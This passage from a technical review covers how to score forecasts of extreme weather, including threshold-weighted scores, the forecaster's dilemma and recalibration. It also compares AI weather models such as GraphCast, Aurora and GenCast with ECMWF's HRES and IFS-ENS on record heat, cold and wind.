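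The other is diffusion, the method behind GenCast. The model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by the present weather. Each step uses a squared-error loss, but it averages only over the futures that fit the partly denoised forecast, and by the last step little uncertainty remains. Different starting noise produces a different, sharp forecast.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles that use these methods or closely related ones. The ensembles beat IFS-ENS on record heat and cold in almost every comparison when measured against ERA5, but results for wind were mixed. The models also differ in training data and design, so the test cannot show how much of the advantage comes from probabilistic training.

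Good relative scores also do not guarantee correct probabilities. For the most extreme heat two days ahead, the AI ensembles' average probabilities ranged from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the observed frequency, while the average for IFS-ENS was about eight times the observed frequency. Only 28 combinations of place and time were that extreme, so these ratios are very uncertain.

CRPS usually scores each location separately, so it does not test whether a forecast is realistic across locations. Suppose a storm will hit exactly one of two neighbouring towns, each with a 50% chance. In one ensemble, the storm hits the first town in half the members and the second town in the other half. In another ensemble, it hits both towns in half the members and neither in the rest. Both ensembles get the same CRPS in each town, but the second gives a 50% chance of no damage and a 50% chance of twice the real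 damage. A network that applies one random disturbance to the whole map may still learn coherent storms, but CRPS does not require it to. Van Velthoven and colleagues did not test local peaks, gusts or spatial coherence, so their results do not show whether the AI ensembles get these right.

There is some evidence of faults at small scales. *Good Forecast, Missing Physics* describes a study in which Hisu Kim, Jin-Ho Yoon and their team examined GenCast's winds at the height of the jet stream in forecasts for 2021. They found that the ensemble's spread grew realistically at large scales, but below about 400 kilometres the winds looked like random noise. AIFS-ENS, ECMWF's AI ensemble, showed the same pattern. The storms in such a forecast can be unrealistic even when the amount of variation is realistic.

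The spread can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to the loss. In the real atmosphere, tiny starting errors grow very fast at small scales and then spread to larger ones, a process known as the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that AI weather models, including those that produce ensembles, lack this rapid growth. They also trained AI models on a simplified mathematical system with large and small scales, using squared error each time. Models that learned from the large scales alone lacked the effect. Models that learned from every scale and time step showed something close to it, but their forecasts of the large scales were about seven times worse. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that the main cause is training data that leave out small, fast processes. With larger starting errors, the spread grew at similar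 rates in the AI and physics-based models, so the missing effect may matter little for ordinary ensemble forecasts.

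## How to score forecasts of extreme events

Measuring a model's errors only on days when an extreme happened can reward exaggeration. Even an ideal forecast underpredicts the extremes on those days, so a forecaster who exaggerates can beat it without knowing anything more about the weather.

### Ten days and a threshold of 40 °C

Suppose extreme heat means more than 40 °C. Out of ten days, nine reach 36 °C and one reaches 42 °C, but nobody can tell in advance which one. An honest forecaster predicts the mean of the possible outcomes, 36.6 °C, every day, while an alarmist always predicts 42 °C.

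| Score (lower is better) | Honest forecaster (36.6 °C) | Alarmist (42 °C) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on the extreme day alone | 29.16 | 0 |
| Mean squared error over all ten days | 3.24 | 32.4 |
| Threshold-weighted squared error over all ten days | 0.4 | 18 |

The alarmist is exactly right on the extreme day and six degrees too high on the other nine, which the first row leaves out. That row is the outcome-conditioned MSE,

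Σ rᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)² / Σ rᵢ,

where xᵢ is the forecast, yᵢ the outcome, and rᵢ is 1 if the outcome passed the threshold and 0 if it did not. Biegert and colleagues point out that the best forecast under this score is the average outcome given that an extreme happens. In the example that is 42 °C, and it would still be 42 °C if the hot day came once in a thousand days. The score rewards a forecaster for treating the extreme as certain.

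If people judge forecasters only after a disaster, the forecasters do best by always predicting one. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. The public often judges forecasters this way. After the L'Aquila earthquake killed 309 people in 2009, Italian prosecutors put a group of seismologists on trial for not warning the public. A court convicted six scientists of involuntary manslaughter in 2012, and the supreme court acquitted them in 2015. Tichy gives the everyday example of a shop that asks whether its forecast was any good only when it runs out of strawberries by midday.

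Lerch and colleagues measured the effect by simulating 10,000 outcomes in which a third of the variance was predictable. A perfect forecaster knew the predictable part, and an "extremist" always added 2.5 to it. Over all cases, the extremist's mean squared error (MSE) was 6.96, compared with 0.67 for the perfect forecaster. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's MSE was lower, at 1.61 compared with 2.12. The extremist also scored better on those outcomes when both gave full probability distributions, so switching to probability forecasts does not solve the problem.

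The extremist lost when the outcomes were much more predictable. A milder exaggeration would still have paid off, though.

Lerch and colleagues applied the same selection to real forecasts of US inflation from four models, covering 1985 to 2011. When they scored only the tenth or so of quarters with the highest inflation, they got the absurd result that all four models appeared to forecast better a year ahead than for the current quarter.

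Selecting cases by the forecast opens other loopholes. Taggart (2021), in *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions*, imagines a weather agency comparing two systems, A and B, on heavy rain of at least 20 millimetres in an hour. If the agency scores only the hours when at least one system forecast that much, B's developers can add favourable hours to the test by having B forecast exactly 20 whenever they expect this to beat A's forecast. If only A's forecasts determine which hours are scored, B's developers can no longer influence the selection, but A's developers can avoid the comparison by never letting A forecast more than 19.9. Grouping forecasts by their value is still a sound way to check one model's calibration, but dropping some of the groups from a comparison between systems creates these loopholes.

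### A squared error for the region above the threshold

A scoring function is consistent for a quantity, such as the mean, if forecasters get their best expected score by honestly reporting that quantity. Gneiting (2009) warns in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that adding weights to a consistent score changes the quantity it rewards. The outcome-conditioned MSE is an example, since it is squared error with a weight of zero on ordinary days.

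Taggart keeps every day and splits the squared error itself. One part covers the range below the threshold and the other the range above it. The two add up to the ordinary squared error, and each is consistent for the mean. The upper part is

s(x, y) = (y − t)₊² − (x − t)₊² − 2(y − x)(x − t)₊,

where t is the threshold and (z)₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The average of s over all cases is the threshold-weighted MSE. The formula is easier to read case by case, as Biegert and colleagues write it out.

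| Case | Score | Example with t = 40 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Hit (forecast and outcome above t) | (x − y)² | forecast 43, outcome 42: 1 |
| Miss (only the outcome above t) | (y − t)² | forecast 38, outcome 42: 4 |
| False alarm (only the forecast above t) | (x − t)² + 2(x − t)(t − y) | forecast 42, outcome 38: 12 |
| Neither above t | 0 | forecast 30, outcome 36: 0 |

Over the ten days, the honest forecaster has one miss that scores 4, for an average of 0.4. The alarmist has one exact hit and nine false alarms that score 20 each, for an average of 18.

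The miss and the false alarm in the table are both off by four degrees, so each has an ordinary squared error of 16. But the false alarm's score is three times the miss's. Biegert and colleagues show that this ratio holds for any two errors that mirror each other across the threshold.

Taggart's interpretation of the score explains why. It assumes many users, each of whom acts if the forecast exceeds a personal trigger temperature. A user regrets the decision only if the trigger lies between the forecast and the outcome, and the regret is the distance from the trigger to the outcome. Squared error is proportional to the total regret over all possible triggers, and the threshold-weighted version counts only triggers above 40 °C. In both examples, the triggers that contribute to the score are those between 40 and 42 °C. They are on average one degree from the outcome when it is 42 °C and three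 degrees when it is 38 °C.

Biegert and colleagues caution that the ratio comes from the formula and does not estimate economic costs. A city that would rather open its cooling centres several times unnecessarily than miss one heatwave has the opposite preference to the one the ratio implies.

The score also cannot distinguish between forecasts that all stay below the threshold. In the ten-day example, constant forecasts of 39.9 °C, 36.6 °C and 10 °C would all score 0.4. Whenever the mean of the possible outcomes is below the threshold, every forecast at or below the threshold is equally good. This is usually the case for record-breaking weather, because the mean seldom exceeds the record even on a day with a raised risk, so the best forecast under this score is usually one that predicts no records.

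Even so, the split can show differences that an overall average hides. Taggart simulated 10,000 cases for two forecasting systems. System A made small errors when the outcome was low and large ones when it was high, while system B's errors were about the same size throughout. Their mean squared errors were 4.14 and 4.02, too close for a statistical test to distinguish. Above the threshold, A scored 3.53 and B 1.36. Below it, A scored 0.61 and B 2.65.

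### Scores for probabilities

For forecasts that give probabilities, the counterpart of consistency is propriety: a score is proper if forecasters can expect their best result by stating the probabilities they believe. The simplest proper score for a yes-or-no event is the Brier score, which Price and colleagues used to test GenCast on extremes:

BS = (p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 for an event and 0 for a non-event. It rewards high probabilities before events and low ones before non-events, but it ignores how far beyond the threshold an event went.

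The CRPS applies the Brier score to every possible threshold z and adds up the results:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Here F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome y will be at most z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y was at most z and 0 otherwise. For an ensemble, this formula gives the same number as the one used for GenCast. The CRPS rewards a forecast distribution that is narrow and centred in the right place. It weights every part of the temperature range equally.

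Tilmann Gneiting and Ranjan proposed the threshold-weighted CRPS in 2011. In its simplest form, it keeps only the part of the integral above the threshold:

twCRPS = ∫ₜ^∞ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

The threshold-weighted continuous ranked probability score rewards the right probability of passing the threshold and every level beyond it. The score stays proper because the evaluator chooses the weight beforehand, based on the temperature level z and not on the outcome y. Lerch and colleagues recount Gneiting and Ranjan's proof that if evaluators instead multiply a proper score by a weight on the outcome, forecasters do best by multiplying their true probabilities by the same weight. If ordinary days have a weight of zero, the best strategy is to give ordinary temperatures no probability.

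In the ten-day example, an honest probability forecast gives 36 °C a 90% chance and 42 °C a 10% chance. The alarmist is certain of 42 °C, and a complacent forecaster is certain of 36 °C.

| Score (lower is better) | Honest | Alarmist | Complacent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS on the extreme day alone | 4.86 | 0 | 6 |
| Brier score for passing 40 °C | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| CRPS over all ten days | 0.54 | 5.4 | 0.6 |
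| Threshold-weighted CRPS over all ten days | 0.18 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

The honest forecaster ranks first on all three scores that cover the ten days. But the complacent forecaster, who gives extreme heat no chance, is only 11% worse on the Brier score. If the hot day came once in a thousand days, that gap would shrink to 0.1%. A forecaster who rules out a very rare event can score almost as well as one who warns of it.

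Luck can easily reverse such a small difference. If each day has an independent 10% chance of extreme heat, about 35% of ten-day tests will have no extreme day, and the complacent forecaster will win all of those. Lerch and colleagues found the same effect in simulations with 100 cases. As they raised the threshold until few or no outcomes exceeded it, the threshold-weighted CRPS increasingly favoured a forecast that gave extremes too little probability. The weighted scores were also not consistently better than ordinary ones at detecting which of two forecasts was closer to the truth. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also warns that rare events can require large samples even when a suitable score exists.

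Raising the threshold removes part of the integral, so the threshold-weighted CRPS of the same forecasts can only fall or stay the same. A lower score at a more extreme threshold is therefore not evidence of skill, so Van Velthoven and colleagues compare models with a baseline at each threshold separately. The usual baseline, the historical frequency of each temperature, doesn't work for records. The archive contains nothing beyond its own record, so this baseline, like the complacent forecaster, gives any new record zero probability. They use IFS-ENS instead.

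They also split each score into the part from cases with a record and the part from cases without one, dividing both by the total number of cases. A reader can then tell whether a model's advantage comes from forecasting records or from raising fewer false alarms. They report the ordinary CRPS as well, because the weighted score is the same for any two forecasts that differ only below the threshold.

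### Recalibrating every model first

Physics-based models have no training loss, so a comparison based on RMSE may favour AI models for reasons unrelated to how much information their forecasts contain about the coming weather. *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with simulated forecasts that all contain the same information. One gives the mean of the possible outcomes, one gives the median, and one gives a high value that the outcome exceeds 10% of the time, and each wins on a different score.

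Their remedy is the potential CRPS. For one model at one place and lead time, they use all the test forecasts and outcomes to replace each forecast with a probability distribution. They choose the distributions that give the lowest average CRPS, subject to the rule that a higher forecast must never lead to a lower distribution. Statisticians call this isotonic distributional regression. The resulting average is the model's potential CRPS. In the simulation, it is 3.52 for all three forecasts.

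The potential CRPS measures how well a model orders cases and ignores whether its numbers are right. In the ten-day example, the honest forecaster and the alarmist each repeat one number. Recalibration turns both numbers into a 90% chance of 36 °C and a 10% chance of 42 °C, so both forecasters get 0.54. A third, cold-biased forecaster can tell the days apart but predicts 30 °C for the ordinary days and 31 °C for the extreme one. Recalibration turns 30 into 36 and 31 into 42, so this forecaster gets a perfect score of zero.

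In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) extended the method to extremes by scoring the recalibrated distributions with the threshold-weighted CRPS. Where the threshold changes from month to month, they first express each forecast and outcome as a distance from the threshold. The resulting score measures how much an experienced user could learn about extremes from a forecast. For example, if temperatures above 40 °C have often followed forecasts of 38 °C, a forecaster who knows this can issue a warning when the forecast is 38 °C.

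Such a user must learn the correction from past forecasts, whereas the potential CRPS uses one fitted to the test data. Gneiting and colleagues found that this makes little difference on average. The potential CRPS of HRES closely matched the actual CRPS of ECMWF's ensemble, although it was somewhat better at one day ahead and worse at seven and ten days.

Biegert and colleagues learned the correction for HRES and Pangu-Weather from forecasts for 2018 and 2019 and applied it to 2020. The ranking of the two models mostly held at thresholds that mark the most extreme 1% of values, but the gap between the potential and achieved scores generally widened as the thresholds became more extreme.

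The weighted version also fails to penalize some false alarms about records, because the recalibrated distributions contain only values that occurred during the test. At a place with no record in the test year, they give records no probability, so every model gets a perfect score there however many false alarms it raised. In the 2020 data that Biegert and colleagues used, only about a third of grid points had a monthly heat record.

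### Uncertainty, discrimination and miscalibration

Recalibration also makes it possible to split an average score into three parts:

average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration.

Uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the average outcome of the test. It is the same for every model, and for squared error it equals the variance of the outcomes. For single-valued forecasts, recalibration replaces each value with the average outcome that followed forecasts of about that value, without changing the forecasts' order. Discrimination is how much the recalibrated forecasts improve on the uncertainty score, and miscalibration is how much worse the original forecasts score than the recalibrated ones.

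| Forecaster | MSE | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (always 36.6 °C) | 3.24 | 3.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Alarmist (always 42 °C) | 32.4 | 3.24 | 0 | 29.16 |
| Cold-biased (30 °C, or 31 °C before the extreme day) | 44.5 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 44.5 |

The cold-biased forecaster has the worst MSE of the three, but it is the only one with any information about which day will be extreme. Users should choose it if they can correct the bias, and the honest forecaster otherwise.

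The same split works for the threshold-weighted MSE. Its miscalibration term counts only errors that involve values above the threshold, so a model can do poorly on mild days and still be well calibrated for extremes. The split has no sensible meaning for the outcome-conditioned MSE, because a forecast that was perfectly calibrated in that sense would have to predict an extreme every time.

Even a perfect model can be miscalibrated in this sense. In the earlier example of an ideal forecast, the outcome has a variance of 1, of which 0.75 is predictable. The ideal forecast of the mean has a discrimination of 0.75 and no miscalibration. A perfect physics-based model that produces one realistic outcome has a discrimination of only 0.56 and a miscalibration of 0.06, because its output includes random detail.

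Recalibration can reduce the effect of this random detail but cannot remove it. In a large test, the potential CRPS would be about 0.28 for the ideal mean and a worse 0.37 for the single realistic outcome. The potential CRPS, which Gneiting and colleagues designed for fair comparisons, therefore still somewhat favors a smooth forecast over a realistic one from an equally good model. It measures the information in each single forecast, which can differ from the information each model could provide as an ensemble.

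### Properties of the tail that no score can assess

Some questions about extremes concern the far end of a distribution, such as what the highest possible temperature is, or how quickly the probability falls as the temperature rises. Statisticians describe that rate of fall with numbers such as the tail index and the extreme value index. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, proved that no scoring function can reliably give the best score to the right answer to such questions.

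A property of a distribution is elicitable if some score exists for which the true value is always the single best answer. The mean, the median and other quantiles are elicitable. (A quantile is a level that the outcome stays below with a given probability.) The tail properties in the proof all behave differently when one distribution is mixed with another. If T is such a property, then

T(λF₁ + (1 − λ)F₀) = max(T(F₀), T(F₁))

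for any share λ between 0 and 1. Suppose the highest possible temperature is 45 °C under one weather pattern and 50 °C under another. If there is any chance at all of the second pattern, the highest possible temperature is 50 °C.

Suppose a score always gave the right answer the best expected score. Then "45" would have a better expected score than "50" when the 45 °C pattern is certain, and a worse one when the 50 °C pattern is certain. As the chance of the 50 °C pattern rises from zero to one, the difference between the two expected scores changes linearly, so at some chance in between they are equal. But "50" is the only right answer at that point, so its expected score should be better, which contradicts the assumption.

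Asking for the whole probability distribution does not help. Brehmer and Strokorb proved that under any proper score, a forecast with a completely different tail can come arbitrarily close to the best expected score. In the ten-day example, adding a one-in-a-thousand chance of 60 °C to the honest probability forecast makes the highest temperature it allows 18 degrees too high. Yet its expected CRPS rises only from 0.54 to 0.54002, and its threshold-weighted CRPS from 0.18 to 0.18002. A higher threshold or a different weight would not solve the problem, because the theorem covers all proper scores.

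Despite the theorem, evaluators can still use the Brier score to assess forecasts of the probability of passing a fixed threshold, even a record value. They can also score forecasts of a high quantile, and of the average outcome beyond it if the forecaster states the quantile as well. Brehmer and Strokorb note that these are usually the quantities people need in practice, and that the tail index is mostly a tool for estimating them. They add that a valid score may still vary so much between samples that a test of realistic size cannot show which forecast is better.

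### When the alarmist is right

The score for a quantile at level α is

(1{y < x} − α)(x − y).

With α = 0.95, a forecast that is one degree too low gets a penalty of 0.95, and one that is one degree too high gets a penalty of 0.05. The best forecast is the temperature that the outcome stays below 95% of the time. Over the ten days, the average penalty is 0.27 for the alarmist and 0.54 for the forecaster who says 36.6 °C.

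The alarmist deserves to win here, because someone designing a hospital's cooling system needs a temperature that the weather will seldom exceed, and 42 °C is the correct choice for that purpose. Unlike the outcome-conditioned MSE, the quantile score counts all ten days and penalizes each overestimate, so the alarmist would lose if the hot day came only once in a thousand days.

Every score therefore reflects a judgement about which errors matter. The outcome-conditioned MSE ignores false alarms, the threshold-weighted MSE penalizes a false alarm more than a miss of the same size, and the potential CRPS does not penalize bias that a user could correct. This is why the same forecasts for 2022 from HRES and the learned models could produce opposite rankings. Taggart, following Gneiting, recommends that evaluators tell forecasters in advance either the score or the quantity to forecast. It is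 usually too late to do this when comparing existing weather models, and Biegert and colleagues, who produced the opposite rankings, consider it an open question whether any score is suitable for judging single-valued forecasts of extremes.

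## Record heat, cold and wind

Since 2024, researchers have published at least six global comparisons of AI and physics-based forecasts of extreme heat, cold or wind. Most of the forecasts come from one public archive, WeatherBench 2. The researchers still disagree about which kind of model is better, partly because they used different scores and partly because they checked the forecasts against different datasets.

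### HRES against three AI models

Zhang and colleagues made the strongest case for the physics-based model, HRES. They compared it with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on every value over land in 2020 that broke the 1979–2017 record for its place and month. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. They scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against the starting states of later HRES forecasts (the HRES analysis).

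Over all cases, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models had smaller wind errors. But for record heat, cold and wind, HRES had the smallest errors at almost every lead time up to ten days. Its advantage was largest in the first few days and shrank after day five.

The ranking held in 2018, across seasons and climate zones, and when Zhang and colleagues kept only the largest record of each month in each grid cell. It also held when they compared each day with a moving 31-day window instead of its calendar month, which cut the number of heat records to 90,471. GraphCast lost in 2020 even though the version they used had also trained on the weather of 2018 and 2019, including any records set in those years.

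Zhang and colleagues also compared HRES with the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, which start from the HRES analysis as HRES does, scoring all the models against that same analysis. HRES again performed best, even though the operational GraphCast had received extra training on HRES analyses from 2016 to 2021, a period that includes the test year.

The AI models' errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which a record was broken. In forecasts made two days ahead, most of this error was bias, with predictions too cool for heat records and too warm for cold ones. HRES's error on cold records stayed nearly constant as the margin grew, and it underestimated heat and wind records only mildly. Zhang and colleagues think the AI forecasts have a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. Even an ideal forecast can show this pattern of errors, so the pattern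 does not prove that a cap exists.

HRES was also better at forecasting where and when records would be broken. The AI models forecast too few records. To allow for this, Zhang and colleagues shifted every forecast by a range of multiples of its usual variability and calculated precision and recall after each shift. At the same recall, HRES had higher precision than GraphCast for heat, cold and wind. The shifts would largely have corrected a general tendency towards mild forecasts, so that tendency cannot fully explain the result. However, this test again checked GraphCast's forecasts against ERA5 and HRES's forecasts against the HRES analysis.

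Zhang and colleagues knew that scoring only observed records rewards exaggeration (the forecaster's dilemma). As a check, they also compared HRES and the operational GraphCast on cases in which both predicted a record. HRES still had smaller errors, though on far fewer cases. This check excludes every record that either model missed and every false alarm that only one of them raised, and the two kinds of model differ most on those errors.

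### Milder extremes and recalibrated forecasts

Two years earlier, Olivetti and Messori had judged AI more favourably in *Do data-driven models beat numerical models in forecasting weather extremes?* They used the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather and 702 forecasts from 2020 for each lead time. Like Zhang and colleagues, they calculated errors only on the cases that turned out to be extreme, but they used a lower threshold, such as the top 5% of values. At a single grid point, that is about 35 cases in the year.

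The AI models could compete with HRES on extremes in most regions. They did best on temperature extremes near the tropics and at shorter lead times. Biegert and colleagues describe the result for the top 5% of heat and wind as a marginal win for AI.

The scoring had the same bias towards exaggeration in both studies, so it cannot explain why their conclusions differ. The lower threshold is one possible reason. Another is that Olivetti and Messori scored all the models against ERA5, which puts HRES at a disadvantage, especially at short lead times, when forecast errors are otherwise small. That could be why the AI models looked strongest at short lead times in their study and weakest there in the later one. The operational GraphCast had also trained on analyses from the test year.

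In June 2026, Biegert and colleagues tested the same three AI models as Zhang and colleagues, also for 2020, but first recalibrated every model so that systematic errors would not affect the scores. They judged all the models against ERA5 and tested air pressure and rainfall as well as temperature and wind. GraphCast scored better than HRES on monthly records for every variable and lead time. The ranking of the models hardly changed as the threshold rose from ordinary values to all-time records.

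These are global averages, and the evidence for any one place is much weaker. Biegert and colleagues tested each grid point, variable and lead time separately, using the top 1% of values. In 93.5% of these combinations, no model was significantly better than all the others. In another 3.4%, every AI model significantly beat HRES but no single AI model beat the rest.

A repeat of the comparison used the HRES analysis as the truth. The operational GraphCast still generally beat HRES on records, but it had trained on analyses from the test year. Pangu-Weather, which had not, beat HRES mainly on record winds and record-low pressure. The AI advantage on temperature records therefore looks less secure in this version of the test.

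If a forecaster fitted the same recalibration to past data, the benefit for records would disappear, because any new record would get zero probability. When Biegert and colleagues tried this for records in 2020, HRES and Pangu-Weather got identical scores. To use the information in the forecasts to warn of unprecedented weather, a forecaster would need a correction that extends beyond past values.

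### Misses, false alarms and the change in ranking

In October, Biegert and colleagues, this time including Zhang, applied several scores to one set of forecasts. They compared HRES with the operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, a learned model from Microsoft. The forecasts started at 708 times in 2022, a year none of the AI models had trained on. All four models started from the HRES analysis, and their forecasts were scored against it. The records again came from ERA5 for 1979–2017.

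The table shows how the models did on heat records over land, with lead times from one to ten days combined. Frequency bias is the number of records forecast divided by the number that occurred.

| Model | Records missed | Forecast records that were false | Frequency bias | Share of threshold-weighted MSE from false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 46.9% | 65.1% | 1.52 | 85.7% |
| GraphCast | 69.9% | 49.8% | 0.60 | 58.8% |
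| Aurora | 73.2% | 29.4% | 0.38 | 19.3% |
| Pangu-Weather | 81.6% | 49.8% | 0.37 | 31.1% |

For every 100 heat records that occurred, HRES caught 53 and raised about 99 false alarms. Aurora caught 27 and raised 11.

A score that covers only observed records excludes all of those false alarms, and HRES generally came first on it at every lead time. The threshold-weighted MSE penalises them heavily, and on it HRES did much worse than all three AI models at longer lead times, and Aurora generally did best. After recalibration, the models were much closer. HRES tended to do best at short lead times, but Aurora or GraphCast overtook it at longer ones on heat and cold.

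The choice between HRES and Aurora therefore depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. Per 100 records, HRES has about 26 fewer misses than Aurora but about 88 more false alarms. If the size of the errors doesn't matter, HRES is the better choice for anyone to whom a miss does more than about 3.3 times as much harm as a false alarm. This assumes that the user takes the forecast temperature at face value. The two models were similarly able to tell records from non-records, so a user who corrected for Aurora's tendency to forecast milder temperatures might remove much of the difference.

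HRES's advantage on observed cold and wind records has a different basis, because it caught more of them while forecasting about as many as occurred (frequency biases of 0.95 for cold and 0.99 for wind). The gap is largest for wind, where HRES caught 38% of the records, Aurora 10%, GraphCast 9% and Pangu-Weather 4%. HRES's forecasts of record wind were still unreliable, since 62% of the records it forecast did not happen. But a user who relied on the wind speeds in the AI forecasts would have had very little warning of record winds.

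### How the choice of truth changes the winner

The verification reference is the dataset that evaluators treat as the truth. To test how much the choice of reference matters, Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the comparison between HRES and the three AI models for 2020. Their version is not an exact replication because it uses a coarser grid and counts records from 1979 to 2019. They kept the forecasts and the selected records the same and changed only the dataset used to calculate the errors.

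The table gives the root mean square error of forecasts two days ahead, in °C for temperature and metres per second for wind. ERA5 determines which cases count as records in every column.

| Cases | HRES, scored against ERA5 | GraphCast, scored against ERA5 | HRES, scored against HRES analysis | GraphCast, scored against HRES analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All temperatures | 1.60 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.36 |
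| Heat records | 2.27 | 1.42 | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| Cold records | 2.51 | 2.00 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| All winds | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Wind records | 1.35 | 1.59 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

For temperature, each model has the smaller error when the dataset closest to it is used as ground truth. The ranking reverses this way in ordinary weather too, not only for records. Pangu-Weather and FuXi show the same pattern. For wind records, HRES has the smaller error whichever dataset is used.

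In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored HRES against the HRES analysis and the AI models against ERA5. In the table, this means comparing HRES's 0.87 on heat records with GraphCast's 1.42. This practice is common because it avoids penalising a model for differences between datasets that have nothing to do with forecasting. On records, however, it can favour HRES, because Zhang and colleagues found that the HRES analysis was slightly less extreme than ERA5 for the heat and cold records identified in ERA5. HRES therefore had a milder target to reach. This cannot fully explain their result, since HRES also won when they used the HRES analysis both to select the records and to score every model.

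When both models forecast a record, which one has the smaller error also depends on the dataset used as truth. Van Velthoven and colleagues found 1,716 cases in which HRES and GraphCast both predicted record heat two days ahead. GraphCast's error was smaller against ERA5 (1.07 °C, compared with 1.31 °C for HRES), but HRES's was smaller against the HRES analysis (0.90 °C, compared with 1.09 °C for GraphCast).

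The two datasets often disagree about whether a record occurred. On the coarser grid, ERA5 had 7,754 values above the old heat records in 2020 and the HRES analysis had 4,102, but only 2,548 were in both. ERA5 comes from an older version of ECMWF's model with a coarser grid. Both counts use old records from ERA5, so a consistent temperature difference between the datasets can by itself create or erase a record.

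In 2022, for example, the highest monthly temperatures over tropical land were generally lower in the HRES analysis than in ERA5. That year's March heatwave in India and Pakistan is clear in ERA5 but weak in the HRES analysis. Over tropical oceans, the highest monthly temperatures were generally higher in the HRES analysis, which shows heat records in the tropical Atlantic almost every month.

Such differences may have affected a further check in the October study by Biegert and colleagues. When they included the oceans and Antarctica, HRES went from forecasting too many heat records to forecasting only 36% as many as occurred. Aurora then had smaller errors than HRES on observed heat records at every lead time, even though this score favours models that forecast extremes often. HRES kept its advantage on cold and wind records.

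### AI ensembles beyond the record

Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble with unprecedented weather, because they learn from the same ERA5 data. In their June study, Biegert and colleagues expected AI ensembles to outperform physics-based ones. They found that GraphCast's recalibrated score closely tracked the actual score of GenCast, its ensemble counterpart, across places and lead times.

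Van Velthoven and colleagues tested this on 2022 weather over land. They compared IFS-ENS with WeatherNext 2, GenCast-mini (a small version of GenCast), and two academic models, ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast. They took the records from ERA5 data for 1979–2021 and, in the main comparison, also checked the forecasts against ERA5.

They also raised the threshold above the old record in steps. A depth of 1 equals the year-to-year standard deviation of that month's highest temperature at that place. If the standard deviation of a town's July maximum is 2 °C, depth 2 means at least 4 °C above the old July record.

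At the record itself, all four AI ensembles had better threshold-weighted CRPS than IFS-ENS for heat and cold at every lead time. Their scores were 18% to 34% better for heat and 34% to 41% better for cold at two days, but only 2% to 10% and 9% to 17% better at ten days. At depth 2, the two-day advantage for heat rose to between 55% and 62%. For cold, it rose for WeatherNext 2 but fell for the other three.

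The results for wind varied by model. ArchesWeatherGen beat IFS-ENS at every depth up to 2 and at every lead time. Two days ahead, WeatherNext 2 and U-Cast were about 16% better than IFS-ENS at the record, but by ten days they were slightly worse at depth 2. GenCast-mini was worse than IFS-ENS throughout.

A model can score better without better forecasting the records that happen. WeatherNext 2 scored 21% better than IFS-ENS on record heat two days ahead, but about 99% of the gain came from cases in which no record was broken. It gave less probability than IFS-ENS to records that did not occur, but its penalty on records that did occur was almost the same. Its ordinary CRPS on the observed heat records was 3% worse than that of IFS-ENS, and 18% worse at depth 2.

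Avoiding false alarms is a useful skill for anyone who pays for protection each time a forecast warns of a record, but it would not help a city that wants earlier notice of the heatwaves that do arrive. The other three AI ensembles also did better on the heat records that occurred, and this improvement accounted for 42% to 46% of their gains. For cold at depth 2, even WeatherNext 2's penalty on the records that occurred was roughly half that of IFS-ENS.

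The evidence at the deepest thresholds is limited. The number of heat cases falls from 5,129 at the record to 28 at depth 2 and four at depth 2.5. Each case is one grid cell at one time, so several may belong to the same heatwave.

Van Velthoven and colleagues then scored the forecasts against the HRES analysis. Over all temperatures, the three ensembles trained only on ERA5 had previously beaten IFS-ENS, but their CRPS was now 43% to 61% worse. They also generally did worse than IFS-ENS on heat at the record, but mostly regained an advantage further beyond it. WeatherNext 2, which was trained further on HRES analyses and starts its forecasts from them, had an overall CRPS 31% better than that of IFS-ENS.

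Wessel and colleagues used a finer grid and found a similar dependence. They compared WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast with IFS-ENS on heat over land in 2022, using the HRES analysis as the truth. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 24% better than that of IFS-ENS, and GenCast's was 21% better. Depending on lead time, 39% to 45% of the records were hotter than every member of IFS-ENS, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for GenCast.

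With ERA5 as the truth, the results were inconsistent. Both AI ensembles did better than IFS-ENS on records at noon UTC, but IFS-ENS had the better Brier score at midnight. The AI models lost most of their advantage in mountainous areas, where the HRES analysis includes temperature differences that ERA5's coarser grid smooths out. For 2020, by contrast, a GenCast version trained only on ERA5 clearly beat IFS-ENS when scored against ERA5 but did worst against the HRES analysis.

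Wessel and colleagues also scored the 2022 forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. This is a fairer test because neither AI model trained directly on station data, although ECMWF uses these observations in both of its datasets. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than that of IFS-ENS three days ahead and 19% better three and a half days ahead. GenCast's was 7% and 16% better. Even so, about half of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for IFS-ENS.

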